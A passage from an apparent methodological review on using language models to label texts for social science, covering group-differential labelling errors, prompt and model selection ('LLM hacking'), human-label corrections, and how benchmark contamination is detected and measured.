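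Labelling more tweets doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the parties are again equally hostile but the errors are less lopsided, with 60 false alarms and 40 misses in 1,000 tweets from party A, and 40 false alarms and 60 misses in 1,000 tweets from party B. The labels then put hostility at 32% for party A and 28% for party B. This gap is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 tweets per party and the same error rates, the gap is highly significant even though the parties don't differ.

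Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated the problem with 10,000 patient records and a researcher who wants to know whether a new drug causes more adverse events than an older one. The true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale of logistic regression.

| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
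| Misses 3% of events with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller came closest to the true effect.

Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies with labels from eight open models. In a trial of a reading programme for young schoolchildren, human raters' scores for social studies essays had given an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35, all significant. The scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the human scores but did not produce the largest effect. All eight estimates fell below the original, perhaps partly because ordinary noise in the scores shrinks an effect measured in standard deviations.

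The other study examined whether Russian state television links officials to good economic news more than to bad. The original labels indicated that it does, but labels from two of the eight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, reversed the result. Pairs of labellers disagreed on 29 to 66% of the news items, so they were hardly applying the same category. Because the original labels came from crowd workers, the reversal does not establish which conclusion is right.

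### How often the conclusion changes

Two reanalyses are too few to show how common the problem is. In a much larger test, researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, ranging from 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Gemma to GPT-4o. They used five to seven prompts per task, about nine in ten of them zero-shot, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a social scientist might have, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

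For each hypothesis, they ran a logistic regression with the human labels and another with a model's labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction. The overall risk combines the three rates:

risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversals) / 2.

The false positive rate applies to hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, and the other two rates apply to hypotheses with a significant difference. The formula weights the two groups equally, whatever their sizes.

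| | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Labels chosen at random | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest did hardly better than random labels. Random labels rarely produced a false positive, because their errors were unrelated to the groups being compared. GPT-4o produced one for more than a quarter of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, so its errors must often have differed between the groups, as in the example of the two parties.

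High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. One combination of model and prompt classified the relevance of Gilardi and colleagues' Congress tweets with an F1 of 96%, averaged over classes weighted by size, but still led to the wrong conclusion for 16% of the hypotheses. Even when a conclusion was right, the estimated difference between the groups was off by 41 to 77% on average, depending on the model.

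Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the conclusion counts as wrong although the two results are nearly the same. For GPT-4o, the two estimates differed significantly in 61% of the wrong conclusions, but not in the other 39%. All 18 models also date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. However, the researchers generally removed texts on which human coders disagreed. A real study would have to include such texts, so models may do worse there.

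This filtering also explains an apparent conflict with Nakamura and colleagues. The larger test found no significant link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. But only five of the tasks left after filtering had agreement that was measurable and less than perfect, so there was very little to compare.

### Average risk and deliberate choice

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to predict which conclusions would be wrong, but it explained only 15.4% of the variation. Whether the analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 56.6% of that explained variation, the task for 20.8%, and how close the result was to the significance threshold for 10.2%. The language model's F1 accounted for 7.7% and the choice of language model for 2.5%. Including examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1%, and the prompt's level of detail for 0.01%.

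A researcher who was free to choose among the models and prompts could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference. The same researcher could have hidden 98.1% of the real differences and reversed about 68% of them. Researchers call this LLM hacking, whether it is deliberate or accidental. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered these rates to 69.7% for false positives, 68.1% for hidden differences and about 20% for reversals.

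The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose two prompts each lead to the wrong conclusion on 30 of 100 hypotheses. Their average risk is identical, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in risk. But if they fail on different hypotheses, someone who runs both and reports the preferred result can be wrong on 60. The statistical model also included only whether a prompt was long or short and whether it contained examples. Two detailed zero-shot prompts with different wording had the same values for both variables, so the model could not have detected the effect of a paraphrase.

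The researchers say that a handful of paraphrases is enough to make almost anything significant, but their figures combine the effects of changing the prompt and changing the model. The 94.4% comes from choosing among up to 18 models as well as among the prompts for each task. Changing only the wording for a single good model would give fewer chances to get a significant result.

Registering the model and prompts in advance prevents this kind of selection, provided that the researcher has not already tried them on the data. More strictly, the researcher can register the analysis and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, for which nobody can have tuned the prompt. In a trial on two tasks with known answers, this procedure would have kept about 73% of successful manipulations from carrying over to the next model. In a preregistered test, six of seven manipulations failed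 to carry over. The procedure does not address unintentional errors that differ between groups.

### Corrections that use human labels

To correct those errors, researchers can have people label a random sample of the texts and measure how far the model's labels are off. For a simple share, the calculation is

corrected share = model's share in all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample,

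where a hostile tweet counts as 1 and any other as 0. In the first example above, the model labels 40% of party A's tweets as hostile. If people check 100 of them at random, they should find about 10 false alarms, which gives a corrected share of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. For party B, the result is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and the false difference disappears.

Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to regressions. It replaces the model's label Ŷ for each text with

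Ŷ + (R/π)(Y − Ŷ),

where Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of checking it. With π = 0.1, a false alarm that a person catches becomes 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. As a label for one tweet this is absurd, but it stands in for the nine similar errors that nobody checked, so the averages come out right. The method works however biased the model is, as long as the researcher knows π and every text has some chance of being checked.

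Correcting the estimate makes it less precise. With 100 checked tweets per party, the corrected difference between the parties has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points for the tweets collected. The human labels alone would give a margin of about 12 points, so the model still helps, but a real difference of 5 points would usually go undetected.

The replication of 37 tasks shows the same trade-off between false positives and missed effects. Using the model's labels alone, or replacing them with human labels where available, gave false positives in 30 to 38% of cases. A correction called confidence-driven inference, in which people check more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simple replacement.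 They therefore suit a researcher announcing a new discovery better than one checking whether a known effect exists.

Using 1,000 human labels and none of the model's gave the lowest overall risk on average, about 20%. This result may overstate the advantage of human labels, because the reference conclusions came from human labels for the whole dataset. Some datasets had fewer than 2,000 texts, so the 1,000 labels made up more than half of those used for the reference. When there were very few human labels, adding a strong model's labels reduced the risk.

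All these corrections assume that the human label is right. For texts without a single right answer, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, with a lower bound that counts every ambiguous text as "no" and an upper bound that counts every one as "yes". If 25% of each party's tweets are clearly hostile and another 10% are ambiguous, each party's share of hostile tweets lies between 25% and 35%, and the difference between the parties could be anywhere from −10 to +10 points. Having people read every text to find the ambiguous ones would defeat the purpose of using a model, so they use disagreement among several models as a rough guide and correct it with a random sample that people have checked. They concede that the range may be too wide to be useful when many texts are ambiguous.

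## Evidence that models had already seen the test tasks

Many public test sets for text classification, along with labelled examples of the same tasks, have been online for years. A model that trained on this material may score higher on a benchmark than it would on a researcher's own texts. Its score would also be weak evidence of whether it can do the task without labelled examples. Researchers can check for such exposure in several ways, but all of them can produce false positives or miss real cases.

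### Test-data, task and soft contamination

Suppose a sentiment test includes the review "Gorgeous to look at and a chore to sit through", with the correct label "negative". Several kinds of training text could help a model classify it correctly.

| What the training data contains | Kind of contamination |
|---|---|
| The same review without a label | Test-data contamination, text only |
| The same review marked "negative" | Test-data contamination, text and label |
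| An unrelated review marked "negative" | Task contamination |
| "Lovely images, but I was bored from start to finish", marked "negative" | Soft contamination |

Memorizing the label of a test review does not help a model classify a new one, so test-data contamination misleads anyone who uses the score to choose a model. Task contamination is less of a problem for that purpose, because a model that learned the task from other labelled reviews can apply it to new ones. It matters more to someone trying to explain the ability, since the model may have learned from labelled examples, as a fine-tuned classifier does. Soft contamination can mislead both groups, depending on how closely the new texts resemble the reworded test texts.

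Researchers disagree about how much of this to call contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, use the word only when the training data gives a clue to the correct label of at least one test item. Seeing a test review without its label would not count, and neither would training on the same task with other reviews, although they concede that a model trained this way may no longer be zero-shot. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, use a broader definition. They compare the model to a student who, before an exam, might have seen the questions in different words, heard that most of the answers are C, obtained the actual questions, or obtained the questions with the answers.

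### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training text for the test items, usually by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Like the GPT-3 team, Wei and colleagues removed every test item that shared a run of roughly 13 tokens with the pretraining text, then compared results on the remaining "clean" items with results on the full test. This doesn't always work. Two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2, overlapped almost completely with the pretraining text, so hardly any clean items were left.

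A match may also contain a test item's text without its answer. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues searched C4, the collection of web pages used to pretrain their model T0, for the tests they planned to use. They split each item into pieces of 16 tokens, looked for exact copies and inspected the matches by hand. For two entailment tests, they counted matches for the premises (the given texts) separately from matches for the hypotheses (the statements that may or may not follow from them).

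| | Premises found in C4 | Hypotheses found in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 337 of 1,000 (33.7%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| RTE | 329 of 3,000 (11.0%) | 156 of 3,000 (5.2%) |

Many of the premises turned up in a web crawl, which is expected because premises often come from web pages. The label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a page that contains only the premise cannot reveal it. The RTE hypotheses that turned up were mostly short factual sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Seeing such a sentence in training might help a model judge whether it is true, but does not give the model the test's answer, which is whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

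*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports a similar pattern for GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes the film reviews of SST-2. The researchers searched C4 and found from less than 2% to more than 50% of the test inputs, depending on the dataset. They found no cases in which hosting a dataset on the web had put inputs and labels into C4 together. A high overlap figure can therefore greatly overstate how many answers a model has seen.

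Exact matching also misses copies with different formatting or wording. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, found both false matches and missed copies when they searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Some matches were meaningless, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the search missed some real copies because their formatting had changed.

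All ten models that Godey and colleagues compared did better on the matched questions than on the rest, by 3.8 to 8.5 percentage points. Most of these models had not been trained on OLMo 2's data. They may have seen the same questions elsewhere on the web, but the researchers acknowledge that the matched questions may also be easier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a search for runs of eight tokens flagged so much of some tests that the developers could not estimate how much contamination had raised the scores.

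### Quality filters that favour test-like text

The same search found exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in OLMo 2's training data, but for only 1% in the training data of its predecessor, OLMo 1. Godey and colleagues suspected that the increase came from the filters developers use to select high-quality web pages. To test this, they mixed 35 benchmark questions and their solutions into 99,965 ordinary web documents. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (difficult science questions). Four filters then ranked all 100,000 documents by quality.

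The DCLM filter, which was used for OLMo 2's data, ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5% of documents. These 25 items made up 0.025% of the collection. Keeping only the top 5,000 documents would retain all 25 and raise their share twentyfold, to 0.5%. Filtering can therefore increase the share of test material even if nobody adds any deliberately, as long as some is already on the web.

The DCLM filter was trained to distinguish instruction data and popular Reddit explanations from general web text. A question followed by a clear answer closely resembles that instruction data and those explanations. The filter that Godey and colleagues built for their own models, which rates qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, did not noticeably favour benchmark items.

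The test included no text-classification datasets, and a bare list of reviews and labels might not rank as highly as a solved exam question. Such filters probably also keep more of the ordinary pages on which someone asks a question and gets an answer. According to the task-inference explanation, models learn to perform tasks from such pages. If filtering the training data improves zero-shot scores, either exposure or task inference could explain the improvement.

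### Asking the model for examples

Outsiders usually cannot search the training data of commercial models, but they can prompt the models. Li and Flanigan prompted each model to write training examples for a task and treated any valid example as a sign of contamination, even if it was not a copy. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, had no instruction tuning and could not follow the request. The later davinci-002 produced examples for 7 of 16 tasks, and davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each produced them for 13.

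A model that has learned what a task involves can make up an example without having seen one, so its examples don't prove that it saw the test data. OpenAI released davinci-003 in November 2022, yet the model could write examples of the task in NewsMet, a 2023 dataset of news headlines labelled by whether they are metaphorical. Those examples are unlikely to have come from the dataset, unless its creators had tried it on OpenAI's models before releasing it or OpenAI later updated the model. They could have come from other material about metaphors, or the model could have made them up because it had learned what a metaphor is.

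The increase from 7 tasks to 13 is also ambiguous, since davinci-002 and davinci-003 have the same stated training cutoff of June 2021. OpenAI may have added labelled examples in later training, or davinci-003 may have been better at following the request.

The method also misses real contamination. Alpaca's instruction data contains eight examples of the SST-2 task and four of the NewsMet task, but Alpaca produced none for either when asked.

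Xu and colleagues ask a model a series of questions about a benchmark and combine its answers into one contamination score. They then reduce the model's accuracy in proportion to the score:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − contamination score).

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, scored 73.2% on SST-2 and had a contamination score of 41.8%, so its adjusted accuracy was 42.6%. That is worse than guessing on a test with two about equally common labels, and even a model with no exposure to the test should do no worse than guessing. Xu and colleagues say that the adjusted figure is not meant to be the model's true accuracy without contamination, but it has no other obvious use.

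### Checking for exact reproduction

A stricter test is whether a model reproduces the original word for word. Li and Flanigan used Spider, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They withheld the table and field names from the models and counted how many of the generated queries exactly matched the originals. Across models, the number of matches correlated strongly with accuracy on the task (0.88). An exact match is better evidence of memorization than a made-up example, but a good model can guess a common name such as "student". Better models would both guess more names and write better queries, which could explain some of the correlation. Li and Flanigan could not determine how much of the accuracy was due to contamination.

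A match between a model's answer and the dataset's label does not show that the model saw the label in training, because any competent model will write "negative" after a bad review. Researchers can check whether a model can reproduce the review itself, but even a perfect copy would not show that the training data also included its label.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, tested whether 11 models had memorized essays from two public collections, one of them available since 2012. The researchers gave each model the first 150 words of essays and compared its continuations with the originals. For comparison, they used synthetic essays written after the models' training. None of the 22 combinations of model and collection showed unusual overlap. The researchers concluded only that there was no detectable word-for-word memory, because such tests detect memorization poorly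 and a negative result is weak evidence that a model has not seen the essays.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports signs of contamination in 67.9% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. For three newer datasets, the figure was at most 1.7%. But detection methods can contradict each other. On the translation dataset Flores, earlier methods flagged all seven models, while the STAMP method flagged only 1.2% of model-language pairs.

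### Datasets from before and after data collection

Comparing a model's scores on datasets released before and after its training cutoff can reveal exposure to test tasks even when no copy of them can be found, but other differences between the older and newer datasets can also cause a gap in scores.

Li and Flanigan made this comparison in 2023 with 12 models and 16 classification datasets. Five models were versions of GPT-3, and the other seven were open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, such as LLaMA and its instruction-tuned variants Alpaca and Vicuna. The tasks included sentiment, entailment and paraphrase detection. In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was released before the collection of the model's training data ended. In the other 56, it was released afterwards.

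Models beat the majority baseline significantly more often on the earlier datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. The following counts, based on the published zero-shot accuracies, include every pair in which the model beat the baseline, however small the margin.

| | Dataset released before data collection ended | Dataset released afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002, davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 of 36 (89%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
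| The other nine models | 35 of 100 (35%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |
| All models | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |

Li and Flanigan then set aside five of the 56 later pairs because the model could write examples of the task. Of the remaining 51, only one was significantly above the baseline in either setting. In that pair, davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, was tested on sentiment towards people and organisations in the news. It scored 50.4% without examples, against a baseline of 39.7%. They concluded that models rarely beat the majority baseline on classification tasks with no possibility of contamination.

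### Does the 1-in-51 result show contamination?

The five excluded pairs all involve the three strongest models. Three are those models on FOMC, a dataset of statements from the US central bank labelled by their stance on interest rates, and the other two are davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on NewsMet. Without examples, the three models scored 61.5%, 54.0% and 59.5% on FOMC, against a baseline of 49.4%. The exclusions removed some of the best results on newer datasets, based on a test in which understanding can look like memory. But restoring all five pairs would raise the count of pairs significantly above the baseline only to 4 of 56, because the NewsMet scores were not significantly above it.

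The choice of models matters more.

| Models | Pairs among the 51 | Significantly above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| davinci, Fairseq MoE, GPT-J, OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA (no instruction tuning) | 31 | 0 |
| davinci-001 | 7 | 1 |
| Alpaca and Vicuna | 6 | 0 |
| davinci-002, davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 0 |

Most of the pairs come from models without instruction tuning, which often failed to give a usable answer. On the two news-sentiment datasets, davinci, Fairseq MoE and GPT-J all scored below 5% without examples, although guessing among three labels would get about 33%. On SST-2, davinci scored 0.3% without examples and 91.7% with them, so it could evidently judge sentiment, and the examples showed it how to answer. Trouble with the answer format doesn't fully explain the untuned models' results, because they did not significantly beat the baseline on the newer datasets even with examples.

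The three strongest models contribute only seven pairs, and six of those involve either NLI4Wills, which tests whether statements in a will are legally valid, or CREPE, which tests whether a question rests on a false assumption. Li and Flanigan had dropped tasks known to be hard for language models, and the accuracy of fine-tuned models on the remaining tasks was unrelated to release year. However, a dataset can be easy for a fine-tuned model and still hard for a prompted one, as was true of the codebook categories in earlier sections.

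Li and Flanigan also argue that instruction tuning cannot explain the GPT-3 models' progress. They report that davinci-002 did better than davinci-001 on the older datasets but worse on the newer ones. Their accuracy figures only partly support this. Without examples, davinci-002 was less accurate on five of the seven newer datasets, but with examples it was more accurate on five of the seven. Three of the seven came out after davinci-001's cutoff but before davinci-002's, so exposure should have helped davinci-002 on them, but its zero-shot accuracy was lower on all three.

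Their search of Alpaca's and Vicuna's instruction data gives similarly mixed evidence. Alpaca was 14.6 points more accurate than LLaMA on SST-2, averaged over prompts with and without examples. But it gained more on CREPE, 24.2 points, although the search found no examples of that task. Much of that gain may have come from learning to give a valid answer, since Alpaca still scored below the majority baseline.

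The gap between older and newer datasets remains even among the three strongest models, so exposure to the test tasks probably raised some scores. But the data are not enough to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of unusual tasks. The 1-in-51 figure reflects how weak most of the models were.

### Newer models and newer datasets

No published study seems to have repeated this comparison for text classification with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which tests whether models can infer people's race from their names. It uses North Carolina's public voter file, in which people report their own race. Anthropic's Haiku, whose training data runs to July 2025, was right for 82.6% of voters who registered before then and 81.5% of the 675 who registered after. The margin of error rules out a drop of more than 5.0 points. Gemini and Qwen were slightly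 more accurate for the later voters, but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for race. The models evidently did not depend on remembering individual records, but they may still have learned the task from lists of names with race labels, which this comparison cannot detect.

Two other recent comparisons found no clear drop either, but neither is very informative.

- In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026), models extracted information from documents. GPT-5 was 86.7% accurate on 27 news articles published after the cutoff and 80.0% overall. The researchers attribute the higher score to the newer articles' more uniform structure.
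- *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings. After controlling for difficulty, the researchers found no consistent advantage for older findings, but the margins of error were often more than ten points.

Models are clearly more accurate when their training text states the answer. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) asked models to forecast events, some of which had already happened before the models' cutoffs. Accuracy on those events was higher by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet. Models can learn who won an election from news reports, but few web pages state which label a researcher gave to a particular sentence, so classification scores should depend less on this kind of memory, except on well-known public test sets.

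Two studies discussed in earlier sections show that current models can beat the majority baseline on labels that were probably not in their training data, so Li and Flanigan's 2023 conclusion does not hold for these models. In the South Slavic study, the best prompted models did about as well as fine-tuned classifiers on private topic sets, which a model that always chose the most common topic would be very unlikely to do. All but the weakest of the models that Nakamura, Tan and Yean tested agreed with freshly made human labels clearly better than chance, which a model that always gives the most common label cannot do. These results do not rule out task contamination, since the models may have trained on labelled examples of similar tasks.

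### How reliable is a training cutoff?

Before-and-after comparisons depend on knowing when a model's training data ends, but the published cutoff may not cover all of its training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that a stated cutoff usually applies to pretraining, and that developers may add newer material in later stages. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2025, so a test published between those dates could have been in its later training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that many models' knowledge ends at different dates for different phases of training. A model's release date is a safer boundary than its stated cutoff, but using it leaves less time for new datasets to appear.

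A new dataset can also contain old material. *SoftGene* (2026), a study of gene descriptions, used database releases from late 2025 but warns that many of the entries were older and may have been in the training data. Later models can also train on a dataset that no model had seen when it was released, so *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) recommends replacing test texts regularly.

### Models trained only on old text

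Another approach is to train a model on text written long before the test existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. They compared it with a model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computing on modern web pages. The model trained on older text did worse on average, even after they removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two performed similarly on tests of core language understanding and numeracy.

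*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. The paper compares it with talkie and two modern models on science questions (ARC) and on choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text (HellaSwag). Random guessing scores about 25% on each test.

| | Parameters | Training text up to | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
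|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Both models trained on old text clearly beat guessing on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, which were created many decades after that text was written, so a model can score above chance without having seen the test items. Qwen3-4B's much higher scores could come from exposure to the items, but modern text also contains more science, and the old books contain scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same text.

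Some modern text had also slipped through the filters, since talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. A few such facts are unlikely to explain its scores on thousands of test questions. Task contamination is harder to exclude, because old books also contain examples of tasks. Luo and colleagues, for example, took some of their pre-1913 dialogues for instruction tuning from catechisms, which teach religious doctrine through questions and answers.

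## Experiments that plant test material in training

Searching a training set can show that it contains a test item, but not how much that item raised the model's score, since the model might have answered correctly anyway. To measure the effect, researchers plant test items in the training data.

Suppose a model trained on ordinary text labels 60% of a set of reviews correctly. Researchers train a second copy on the same text plus a random half of the reviews with their labels. This copy labels 80% of the planted reviews correctly and 70% of the others. The 10-point difference between the halves is the benefit of having seen those particular reviews. Planting also raised accuracy on the reviews that neither model had seen by 10 points, from 60% to 70%. That gain must come from something the reviews have in common, such as the task or the answer format, and a study that compares only the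 two halves will miss it.

### Planted labels in sentiment and entailment data

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with labelled items from SST-2, its five-label version SST-5, and the entailment dataset SNLI. Each item was a text followed by its label, as in "I love it! 1". They planted the training items and half of the test items. They then fine-tuned the model on the training items, so the final scores are not zero-shot.

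Before fine-tuning, the researchers hid the labels and measured how much more often the model filled them in correctly for planted test items than for test items that had not been planted. They called this difference memorisation, and they called the difference in accuracy between the two groups after fine-tuning exploitation. With 200 copies of SST-5 in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points but exploitation was less than one, so a model can evidently store a label without using it after fine-tuning.

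Exploitation also depended on when the test items were planted. It reached 17 points for SST-5 items planted in the first third of pretraining but was zero for those planted in the last third, even though the model had memorized many of their labels.

The memorisation figures are more relevant to zero-shot classification than the exploitation figures, because they come from the probabilities the model gives the labels directly after the text, without fine-tuning. But few datasets are likely to appear 100 times in so little training text.

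Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested prompted models in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and planted in the training data either the test texts alone or the texts with prompts and answers. They scored sentiment classification by comparing label probabilities, averaged over ten prompts. For the reading test SQuAD, where the model writes its answer, they used F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

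| Planted material | SST-2 accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 9.1 |
| Texts only | 54.9% | 9.8 |
| Texts, prompts and answers | 51.0% | 11.5 |

Planting the answers helped most on SQuAD but not on SST-2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that classification depends mainly on understanding the text, so prompts and labels add little except noise. A simpler explanation is that these models could not classify sentiment at all. Always answering "positive" would have scored 55.8% on their reviews, more than any of the three versions scored, so a change of a few points could reflect how often a model answered "positive". Planting more copies raised accuracy at first but lowered it from about ten copies onwards, which also suggests the models were not simply recalling labels.

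### Test answers compared with other labelled examples

Xu and colleagues tested their contamination score by planting material in the continued pretraining of nine models. In one condition they planted the labelled test items. In another, called task contamination, they planted the dataset's labelled training items, which do not include the test items. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 and on LIAR2, a set of short political claims with six grades of truthfulness.

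| | Nothing planted | Labelled training items | Labelled test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, InstructLM-1.3B | 29.2% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| SST-2, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| LIAR2, InstructLM-1.3B | 15.6% | 29.2% | 29.9% |
| LIAR2, Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4% | 32.2% | 45.7% |
| LIAR2, Qwen2.5-72B | 29.2% | 34.5% | 51.3% |

For the small model on SST-2, other labelled reviews helped as much as the test answers. Some of the 65-point gain probably came from learning to give a valid answer, since the model started at 29%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Still, its score of 94.6% on reviews that had not been planted shows that labelled examples in pretraining can teach a model the whole task.

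The larger models gained much more from the test answers on LIAR2. A review usually contains the evidence for its label, but a political claim rarely contains evidence of whether it is true. A model can learn how the grades work from other labelled claims, but with the test answers it can also learn which claims are false.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.6% on SST-2 with no test material planted, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that it had already seen SST-2. Their experiment cannot establish this, because labelled reviews would add little whether the model had seen the test or could already judge sentiment for some other reason.

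Palavalli and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-2 Large on tasks where the model writes text. When the model summarized news articles, planting either the test items or other items of the same kind raised the word overlap between its summaries and the reference summaries from 27.2 to 29.8. On question answering, the test items tended to help more than the similar items.

### Reworded test items

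To study soft contamination, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that could teach a model to solve a test item, whatever their wording. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, and all of its later training data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such example, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single standard filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces examples, and all the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces examples and 0.6% of the MBPP examples.

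To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or reworded equivalents of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests reasoning about stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The MuSR row for reworded items gives results for the most heavily altered version.

| Planted items | Accuracy before | Planted half, after | Other half, after | Related benchmark |
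|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% to 27.7% |
| MuSR, reworded | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% to 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% to 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% to 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% to 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% to 67.0% |

Training on reworded items from one half of MuSR raised accuracy on the other half by 22 points but barely changed accuracy on a related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the model improves on new items from the same benchmark but not on similar tests.

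The evidence for "shallow" is weaker than the evidence for "generalisation". Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark related to MuSR, so that test may have been too hard to show any improvement. The benchmark related to ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. MBPP had the most suitable comparison, another set of Python exercises called HumanEval. The reworded items raised accuracy on HumanEval by almost 12 points.

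The gains on MuSR also have little to do with the planted items being equivalents of test items. If they did, the planted half should have improved more than the other half. For the other half, the planted items are only further examples of the same kind of puzzle, so the result is closer to task contamination. The model also trained on worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and may have learned a better method from them. Fine-tuning on the most similar texts from Olmo 3's own training data did not help, but none of those texts contained a MuSR-like puzzle. A fairer comparison would use new puzzles of the same type that correspond to no test item, with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5.

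The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of planted items. Among the 0.1% of training examples most similar to an MBPP item, about 40% were equivalent to it, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples overall. They matched this rate for MuSR by putting four reworded versions of each of 125 items into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained without the planted items. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the copy without planted items got worse during training.

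This dose is realistic for simple Python exercises, which are common on the web. It is less realistic for MuSR, because the researchers found no natural equivalents of its items in the data they searched. Planting equivalents of all 125 items at once also meant that one in twenty training examples was a MuSR puzzle.

### Would the same happen with sentiment or topic labels?

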